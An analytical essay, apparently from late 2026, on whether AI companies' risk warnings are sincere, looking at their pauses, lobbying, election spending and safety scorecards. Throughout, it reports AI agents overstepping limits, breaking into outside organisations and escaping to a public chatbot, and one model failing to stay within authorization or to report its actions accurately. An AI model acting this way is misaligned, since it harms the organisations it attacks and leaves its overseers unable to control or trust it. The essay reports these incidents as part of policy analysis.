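Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction theory in a study published in 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose an analysis to suit the results. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various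 dangers.

Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group remained much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. This is evidence against the theory that warnings of extinction distract ordinary readers from present harms.

Whittaker could reasonably reply that a few headlines are a poor substitute for years of coverage, and that she is more concerned about governments than readers. It is harder for a legislature to act on two problems at once than for a person to worry about both, because a committee that spends its autumn on superintelligence has less time for surveillance, however much its members care about it. The experiments didn't test this effect on legislatures, and they took place before the incidents of 2026 made loss of control a major news story.

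Company leaders have also discussed some present harms. Amodei said in January that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and OpenAI's paper proposed a public wealth fund for people who lose out. But both leaders say more about the jobs AI may take than about the present harms that Whittaker and other critics blame on the companies, such as surveillance or the use of artists' work without permission. The charge that warnings distract from present harms is better supported by what these leaders choose to discuss than by the evidence on public opinion.

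### Who gains from the rules?

The theory behind the charge of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler. His paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Governments can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, weaken substitutes for its product and control prices. Each company may gain a great deal from these measures, while the cost is spread over millions of customers who barely notice it, so the companies lobby hard and hardly anyone lobbies against them. One of Stigler's examples was the American airline regulator, which hadn't allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

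Safety rules can keep competitors out even if they apply equally to every developer, because many of the costs are fixed. Suppose testing, audits and paperwork cost every frontier developer $50 million a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so the rules would cost it less than 0.1% of revenue, compared with 10% for a rival with annual revenue of $500 million.

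Anthropic's June proposal exempted most companies below a revenue threshold, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the charge, that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups. The proposal does fit a subtler version, in which the rules would exempt start-ups until they grew large enough to challenge Anthropic, then impose compliance costs that Anthropic could afford much more easily.

Stigler's theory predicts that a company will support rules that burden its rivals more and resist rules that burden mainly itself. Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei wants to keep companies liable for carelessness and let states pass stricter laws, which would burden Anthropic as well as its rivals. But Mowshowitz writes in *AI #191* that the draft bill Anthropic took to Congress in October was weaker than an existing proposal, the FRONTIER Act.

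The theory can be true even if nobody is lying. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, wrote that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two groups of supporters. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because people bought more illegal alcohol when the shops were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to do what the bootleggers also wanted. With AI, the same person can belong to both groups. Amodei can believe that unregulated AI may kill people and also own shares worth billions of dollars in a company that regulation would protect from newcomers.

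A few companies might also end up with more power without planning it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and more concentrated. For example, if Anthropic's Mythos really could break into important software, keeping it from criminals was sensible, but Apple and Amazon got it while most small companies didn't. Whether that trade-off was worthwhile depends on how dangerous Mythos was, regardless of whether Anthropic was pleased to favour large customers.

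### Did caution help sell the shares?

If the companies hoped to win the public's trust by talking about risk, they had little of it to start with. A Pew Research Center study published in April 2025 found that 59% of American adults and 55% of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Leaders were warning about extinction throughout that period, but people were also becoming familiar with ChatGPT and similar products, so we can infer little from the rise about the warnings' effect. Both polls also predate the incidents and slowdown proposals of 2026.

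Anthropic's listing provides some evidence about investors. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October. They lowered that to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and to about $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. The warnings didn't necessarily cause these declines, but it would be hard to claim that they had raised the price sharply. In the end, Anthropic sold its shares for more than it had expected, and The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that investors ordered about six times as many as were available.

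Critics paid more attention to what happened on 30 November. That day Amodei published his second essay on pacing, which announced the training delay, and Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9%. These are the main prices since the listing:

| Date | Price |
|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November | $83.00 |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 |
| Lowest price, apparently the following week | $73.85 |
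| Close, 27 November | $91.88 |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 |

At first glance this is good evidence for Marcus, since a company promised restraint and investors made it more valuable. But there are several other explanations for the rise:

- The stock was very volatile. It had already traded between $73.85 and $115.10 within about a week of listing.
- *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site, notes that the price had been recovering for three trading days before the essay appeared.
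- MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes at the close that day, according to Tech Trenches. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever Amodei wrote. They rose about 7% when the market opened and more than doubled that gain by the end of the day.
- Other companies' shares rose too. The cybersecurity firms Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare gained 10.1% and 11.8%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports unconfirmed rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way for AI to defeat encryption, which could have affected all these shares.
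- If the prospectus had already disclosed the delay, investors had known about the most costly part of the announcement for a month.

Even if the essay caused the rise, that wouldn't show why Amodei wrote it. Investors might have liked the plan because they thought regulation would protect Anthropic's position, or because better security made a disaster less likely. Amodei himself might have expected the price to fall. Likewise, a 16% fall wouldn't have proved that he was sincere.

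The timing of Amodei's promises is better evidence about Marcus's claim than one day's trading. Amodei made more specific commitments after the sale than before it, whereas if Marcus were right, Anthropic should have lost interest in restraint once it had the money. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

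This is only modest evidence against Marcus. Eleven days is a short time, and the company still has an interest in its share price now that trading has begun. Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. Many existing shareholders can't sell yet, but will be able to in stages around the company's first earnings reports. If the promises weaken after those dates, his explanation will seem more plausible.

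### Employees don't speak for the company

Jacob Coxon's resignation shows why it is a mistake to treat a warning from someone who works at an AI company as the company's own message, as critics often do.

When Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". Alexander says Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars. On the day Anthropic listed, Coxon spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. A company that wanted to reassure investors would be very unlikely to arrange such a speech.

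Alexander also cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Big Technology notes that whistleblowers can benefit too, through podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but says this doesn't invalidate their warnings. Those rewards would have to be large to make up for what Coxon probably gave up. He had a much clearer financial reason to stay quiet until the listing than to leave two months before it.

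Serazio nevertheless includes Coxon's warning in the sales pitch, "intentional or not". He might be right about its effect, since a reader could be more impressed by AI and buy a subscription. But if a resignation, a protest and an accusation of recklessness all count as marketing, the word no longer describes anything the company is doing. It is unfair to hold Coxon's post against Anthropic as a publicity stunt, though Anthropic can't take credit for his honesty either.

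Warnings from current employees fall in between. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, and the listing made thousands of its employees millionaires on paper. When he says that AI could kill everyone, a sceptic can reply that this makes his employer sound important. That reply is harder to make when he says that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The statement makes the company look bad, so he has no commercial reason to exaggerate it.

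### When a motive matters

Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, warns against believing insiders just because they are sincere. He thinks nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the rationalist community. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since people who read the same essays and know one another can share the same mistake. This concern applies more to the companies' safety researchers than to Hinton, Bengio or the hundreds of academics in the AI Impacts survey.

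Whether a warning is true doesn't depend on whether the speaker is sincere or profits from it. His motive matters more when we have to take his word for the claim than when we can check it ourselves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Then its developer warns that it is. How far the listener should change his mind depends on how likely the developer was to say so in each case:

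| Chance of a warning if the model is dangerous | Chance of a warning if it is safe | Chance that it is dangerous, after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 69% |
| 90% | 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% |

The developer in the last row gains so much from sounding alarmed that it would issue a warning whether or not its model was dangerous. The listener learns nothing from the warning, so they should still think there is a 20% chance of danger. People who say there is nothing to worry about because companies only warn about AI to sell it are mistaking a reason to ignore the warning for evidence that the model is safe.

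The accusers have interests too. LeCun's company competes for investment with the companies he criticises, and Sacks is a technology entrepreneur who opposes a regulator. If a financial interest were enough to dismiss a claim, we would have to dismiss their accusations as well.

A developer's motive matters much less when other people can examine the evidence. Outside investigators studied what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, and their findings are no less accurate if OpenAI benefits from the publicity. Similarly, anyone can read a proposed law's thresholds and work out which companies would pay, as with the $50 million example above. The possibility that Anthropic would gain is a reason to do that calculation carefully.

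When someone says there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, nobody can check the number against a record of past extinctions. Big Technology calls such numbers guesswork. The estimate rests mainly on the speaker's judgement, so it is fair to ask what the speaker would lose by reaching another conclusion, and whether people without the same interests agree.

A company's motives matter most when it won't show anyone its evidence. In April, Olson wrote that without any insight into the model, it was difficult to tell how much of the alarm about Mythos was scaremongering. People without that insight have little to judge by except Anthropic's reputation for honesty. The same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute published its own evaluation of the model's hacking abilities, which made Anthropic's motives less important.

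## Do the companies act on what they say?

If the leaders of AI companies believe their own warnings, they should sometimes do things that cost their companies money. In the second half of 2026, several of these companies paused training, cancelled a release or delayed a new model. They and their executives also spent heavily on politics, not always in support of the rules they had called for.

### When does an act show sincerity?

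Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs the speaker nothing, so that an insincere speaker could make it just as easily. "Safety is our top priority" is cheap talk. A costly signal is harder to fake, but being expensive isn't enough. An act separates sincere companies from insincere ones only if

cost to a sincere company < gain from being believed < cost to an insincere company.

A company might gain lighter regulation, easier recruitment or more trusting customers. The act usually costs a sincere company less because it values what the act achieves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a model would cost any company $2 billion in sales. A sincere company that values the extra safety at $1.5 billion bears a net cost of $0.5 billion, while an insincere company that doesn't value the safety bears the full $2 billion.

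| Sales lost | Gain from being believed | Who delays? | What a delay tells outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $1 billion | Only the sincere company | The company is sincere |
| $0.5 billion | $1 billion | Both | Nothing |
| $2 billion | $3 billion | Both | Nothing |

A delay can fail to show whether a company is responsible, either because the company loses little by delaying or because looking responsible is so valuable that even an irresponsible company would delay. The second reason may apply to a company that is about to sell shares or has just lost control of its AI agents.

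Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They describe four kinds of costly signal:

- Tying hands means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- Installment costs continue into the future, as when a company commits to lasting outside verification.
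- Reducible costs are paid at the start but can be partly recovered, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

A public promise constrains a company only if somebody notices when it is broken. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define AI Safety Level 4 by the time it reached level 3. It had already dropped that promise when it released Claude 4 Opus with level 3 protections in May 2025. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company's main list of policy changes didn't mention this, though a marked-up document linked from the page did. Anthropic replied that it had changed the system in October 2024 and that its current policy does set capability thresholds for level 4. But the original promise also covered tests that would give early warning of level 4, and few people seem to have noticed when it disappeared. In February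 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which attracted more attention, but the company still went on to hold the largest share sale in history.

### The brief that annoyed Altman

*Decoding Intentions* also compared how OpenAI and Anthropic had released their early chatbots. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for months and published a long document about its risks. The paper argued that the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had drowned out this signal, because it pushed other companies to rush out their own products. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023. The paper considered this delay a costly signal, since Anthropic gave up the chance to be first.

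Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot is weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight. Before ChatGPT, nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be, so Anthropic may not have realised how much it was giving up.

Toner was on OpenAI's board when the brief came out in October 2023. The New York Times reported that Altman reprimanded her because it criticised OpenAI and praised a competitor while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended it as an academic paper. The dispute added to the tensions on the board, which dismissed Altman the following month. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

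Altman had a fair point that regulators might use a director's criticism against the company. His reaction is also evidence that looking careful was worth a good deal to OpenAI. The more a company gains from looking careful, the more it has to give up before its restraint is evidence that it really is careful.

### OpenAI stops and restarts

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it made its research systems more secure. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It also expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing, which adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use.

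The two-week pause is weak evidence of OpenAI's sincerity. Its agents had just broken into another company, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers, so an insincere company would probably have paused too. The monitoring is somewhat better evidence because OpenAI has to keep paying for it after the publicity fades.

OpenAI also published unusually detailed evidence of the effects of its restrictions. On 7 August it decided that Astra, its next flagship model, might have critical hacking abilities and moved it into more secure systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter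 of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

If the restriction was meant to slow OpenAI's most capable model, it worked for at least a week. But most of the computers were soon used for other AI research, so OpenAI lost much less from the pause than it would have if they had sat idle.

The second, longer pause began in September, when OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent in training got access to a public chatbot. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) called the pause brief, but reported on 17 November that OpenAI had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access, which suggests the pause lasted several weeks. OpenAI complains that it had to make this choice without knowing whether its rivals had similar standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια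 και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI did this even though the model, as far as is known, had not attacked anyone outside the company. The public could see that the model wasn't released.

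OpenAI had a commercial reason as well, since businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. It waited only about seven weeks before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Diario TI reports that OpenAI rated it "high" for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had said it would delay a more capable product and then sell one, and it did, but nobody outside the company could tell how much safer the replacement was.

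### Anthropic's longer delay

When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported. On 31 August, it disclosed that it had itself stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during such tests, so this pause has the same weakness as OpenAI's.

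The delay Amodei announced on 30 November is better evidence. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

Amodei acknowledges that a six-week delay may not sound like much but calls it "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (WPXI). Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, half the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in May 2026. The delay could move Anthropic down a place or two among the leaders but wouldn't remove it from the frontier.

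Anthropic has also used the time to move dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers (Parekh). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Moving capabilities researchers is a sacrifice that is hard to fake for long, though Anthropic can move them back.

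Some of the work would appeal to a company that cared only about profit. Anthropic is building more secure computing clusters to stop thieves from copying its models, which are its most valuable property. And since OpenAI had also been pausing, Anthropic probably lost less ground than it would have a year earlier. Both factors make a delay easier to accept for any company, sincere or not, so the delay is weaker evidence of sincerity than its length suggests.

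The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and postponed the full internal use of one model. Amodei says these setbacks have caused "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic kept updating its Mythos and Fable models in recent months, according to the same report, so customers have still had new products.

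METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company can slow down for six weeks and still move faster over the whole year. Readers can't fully check METR's estimate because, according to Diario TI, Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

### Is a 14-day wait trivial?

In November, Amodei also promised that whenever Anthropic trains a model beyond the existing frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for capabilities research, though it can use it for safety work in the meantime. He had just proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

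Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks the offer is absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h who proposes slowing down to 85. He supposes that humans will lose control within six generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself in earnest. At 14 days per generation, the promise would delay the disaster by 84 days, which he considers a poor offer from someone who could stop building the AI altogether.

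Amodei replies that the wait is a "first small step" and an experiment. He says Anthropic may lengthen it, and that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

Like the proposed legal wait, this one would matter more if AI sped up its own development. It would slow a six-month cycle by about 7% and a one-month cycle by about a third. But Häggström's estimate of 84 days is probably too high, because he treats Anthropic as the only developer. If OpenAI didn't wait too, the world would gain less time than Anthropic gave up.

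The 14-day wait is weak evidence of Anthropic's sincerity. A careful company might spend two weeks testing a new model before giving it to its researchers anyway, in which case the promise changes almost nothing. Anthropic also decides which models "advance the frontier". The wait could still be a useful experiment, because a 60-day law would depend on separating safety research from capabilities research, and nobody knows whether a company can do that cleanly. Anthropic could help by publishing what happened during the first few waits, including cases where its staff disagreed about what was allowed.

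Häggström's deeper objection is that someone who may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He calls this position SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), the label Scott Alexander used when he argued against it. Amodei won't adopt the longer wait alone because he thinks being overtaken by a less careful developer would make a catastrophe more likely. That is a reason to avoid a permanent stop, but a weaker reason to choose 14 days rather than, say, 30, when Anthropic has just shown that it can tolerate a six-week delay.

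### The acts compared

Meta also delayed a version of its Muse model. Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay in September, when he suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown because companies could hold back models themselves. Meta had disclosed on 5 August that Muse broke into another company during testing, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. The delay supports Zuckerberg's argument only if companies also hold back models when they haven't just had an embarrassing incident.

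| Act | Length | Likely cost | Did an incident force it? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, July–August | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Moderate, since most computers moved to other work | Yes | Partly, from figures OpenAI published |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | Several weeks | Probably its largest | Yes | Mostly on OpenAI's word |
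| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | About seven weeks until its replacement | Lost sales of an upgrade | No known attack, but poor test results | The missing release, yes; the tests, no |
| Anthropic pauses risky training environments, August | Several weeks | Probably small | Yes, most likely | Mostly on Anthropic's word |
| Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks | Substantial | No, according to Anthropic | METR's embedded team could |
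| Anthropic waits before using new models in capabilities research | 14 days per model | Small | No | Only from inside |
| Meta delays Muse | Unclear | Unclear | Probably influenced by one | The release date, but not the reason |

Anthropic's delay of its next model comes closest to a step that a company would take only if it meant what it said about risk, followed by OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither proves much by itself. Amodei announced the delay when Anthropic was newly listed and had an unusual amount to gain from looking responsible. Astra might have annoyed OpenAI's customers, which gave the company a commercial reason to shelve it.

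In February, before any of these, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration banned it from Pentagon work. This may have been the company's biggest sacrifice of the year. A company that only wanted to look principled could have found a less damaging way than provoking the US government. But the refusal is better evidence that Anthropic will accept losses to limit how people use its models than that it would stop building them.

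### Public calls and private lobbying

Executives can call for regulation in public while their lobbyists work to weaken it. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act. OpenAI had told them in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and the European Parliament's version of the act didn't automatically treat general-purpose AI as high-risk. The report came out a month after Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. The two positions are compatible, because he wanted licences only for much more capable models, but OpenAI was asking for lighter rules on the product it was selling than on future systems.

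California's SB 1047 was a better test, because it would have applied to the companies' next models. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and they would have faced legal action if their models caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, although it would have covered xAI. Anthropic asked for amendments to limit enforcement before harm had occurred, and got many of them. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but didn't quite endorse it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

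The following year, Anthropic backed SB 53, a milder California bill that required developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that the company preferred federal rules but said AI "won’t wait for consensus in Washington". Anthropic already published such policies, so the bill required it to change little. OpenAI didn't endorse the bill and asked Newsom to let companies comply through federal or European arrangements instead.

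OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed New York's RAISE Act when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she had negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. But according to Wired, OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed a 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from liability for a catastrophe if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused it intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI's support is hard to reconcile with its warnings that its product could cause a catastrophe, because the bill would have left other people to bear more of the losses.

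Anthropic has sometimes lobbied against its short-term interests. In 2025 it urged members of Congress to vote against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* that this angered White House officials while most technology companies were trying to win them over.

The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 is much harder to defend. In June, Amodei had written that the government should block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety" (Axios). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*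 adds that the danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could step in. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have done too little damage to meet this standard.

The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, the kinds of rules Anthropic had supported in California. The company had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", as AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports.

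Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the draft put the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wants. He promised to revise the section on state laws. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that lobbyists circulate what they are asking for, so a weak first draft suggests Anthropic would accept a weak law.

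Charlie Bullock offers a better defence of one part of the draft. He wrote on X that Anthropic deserved some credit for proposing "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill", with stronger provisions on auditors' access than the rival FRONTIER Act. The bill's weaker shutdown power might also make sense if Anthropic feared that a hostile president would abuse it (Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic had reason to worry, since AFP reports that Washington had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. That could explain why the draft involves a judge, but not why it would override state laws.

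Six weeks after the draft leaked, Amodei wrote that federal law should set minimum standards that states can exceed, and that regulators should be able to block training. Either he changed the company's position after the criticism, or he asks for more in his essays than the company's lobbyists do. The revised draft should make it clearer which is true.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The company has also spent at least $90,000 in California over the past year promoting policies that favour building data centres, which would help it train larger models.

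### Money in the midterms

Two rival networks of political committees accounted for most of the money spent specifically on AI policy in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and Public First wants stricter oversight. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's political committee raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

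| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Greg Brockman and his wife | Anthropic and AI safety donors |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

These totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which notes that Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so we can't tell from the win rates which network had more influence. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) describes a late October analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections.

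They fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $8 million to keep him out of Congress, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. He lost his primary in June. OpenAI had welcomed his law six months earlier, but its president helped fund the campaign against him.

Brockman gave his own money, so this isn't strictly a broken promise by OpenAI. But he co-signed OpenAI's November proposal to limit superintelligence, so it is fair to ask which of his positions he would pay for. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that he and his wife gave $50 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republican campaigns. He may have become less enthusiastic about this giving. *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* (Daily Caller News Foundation) cites a New York Times report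 that he backed out of giving the network another $25 million in September, the month OpenAI called for mandatory national rules.

Anthropic's spending matches its public position more closely. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and gave $3 million to a committee supporting him (UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*). But Anthropic's $40 million donation isn't much of a sacrifice, because its revenue is $17 billion a quarter, or about $40 million every five hours. The donation is good evidence that Anthropic wants regulation, but it doesn't show whether the company wants it for safety or for commercial advantage, because it would have spent the money in either case.

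According to the New York Times, Meta had put $65 million into its own political committees by February to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Musk outspent all of them, with more than $445 million across the elections, though his interests go well beyond AI.

### What independent scorecards found

The most direct test of voluntary promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025). It used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on the eight commitments they made in 2023, based on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

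A company that scored zero may have protected its models well and said nothing about it. The study measures whether outsiders can tell that a company kept its promise. That is a reasonable test of a public promise, but it favours companies that publish a lot.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies more on judgement. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on 35 indicators, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing, and asked eight experts to grade eight companies. Anthropic did best with a C+, and no company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers whether it has a credible plan for controlling the systems it hopes to build. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so generous grades on that subject were unlikely. But Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which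 suggests the low grade was fair. The index came out before any of the 2026 pauses, so its grades don't reflect them.

The companies' record on the Seoul commitments is mixed. By the end of 2025, 20 companies had signed, and METR counted 12 with published safety frameworks. xAI had only a draft by the February deadline and finished it in August. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a full safety report.

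The frameworks that companies have published also scored low when assessed. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared the 12 frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best feature of every framework would have scored 52%, so the companies could have improved considerably by copying one another.

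None of these scorecards checks whether a company keeps its promises internally when they become hard to keep. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence. Fortune reported the following year that the team responsible for this work never received anything close to that amount, and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power. A scorecard based on public documents could still have given OpenAI credit for the promise.

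### The companies side by side

| Company | Main restraint in 2026 | Positions on state bills | Election spending | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks | Stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, endorsed SB 53, welcomed RAISE, opposed Illinois's SB 3444 | About $40 million for stricter rules | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | Paused its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Opposed SB 1047, didn't endorse SB 53, welcomed RAISE, supported SB 3444 | $50 million from its president and his wife | C+ (2.31) |
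| Google DeepMind | No widely reported training pause | Google opposed SB 1047 and didn't endorse SB 53 | No comparable AI committee | C (2.08) |
| Meta | Delayed Muse | Opposed SB 1047 and didn't endorse SB 53 | $65 million for pro-industry candidates | D (1.10) |
| xAI | No widely reported training pause | Musk supported SB 1047 | More than $445 million from Musk, on many issues | D (1.17) |

The numbers in the last column are grade averages, in which an A is worth 4.

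Anthropic has the best record on most of these measures, but its draft bill is a serious exception. OpenAI made more concessions in 2026 than its political record suggested it would, though mostly after its own agents had caused trouble. Google has attracted less criticism than either, partly because it says less. Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it in September.

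Comparing words with actions also favors companies that make few promises, because they have fewer to break. xAI, for example, has made few detailed safety pledges.
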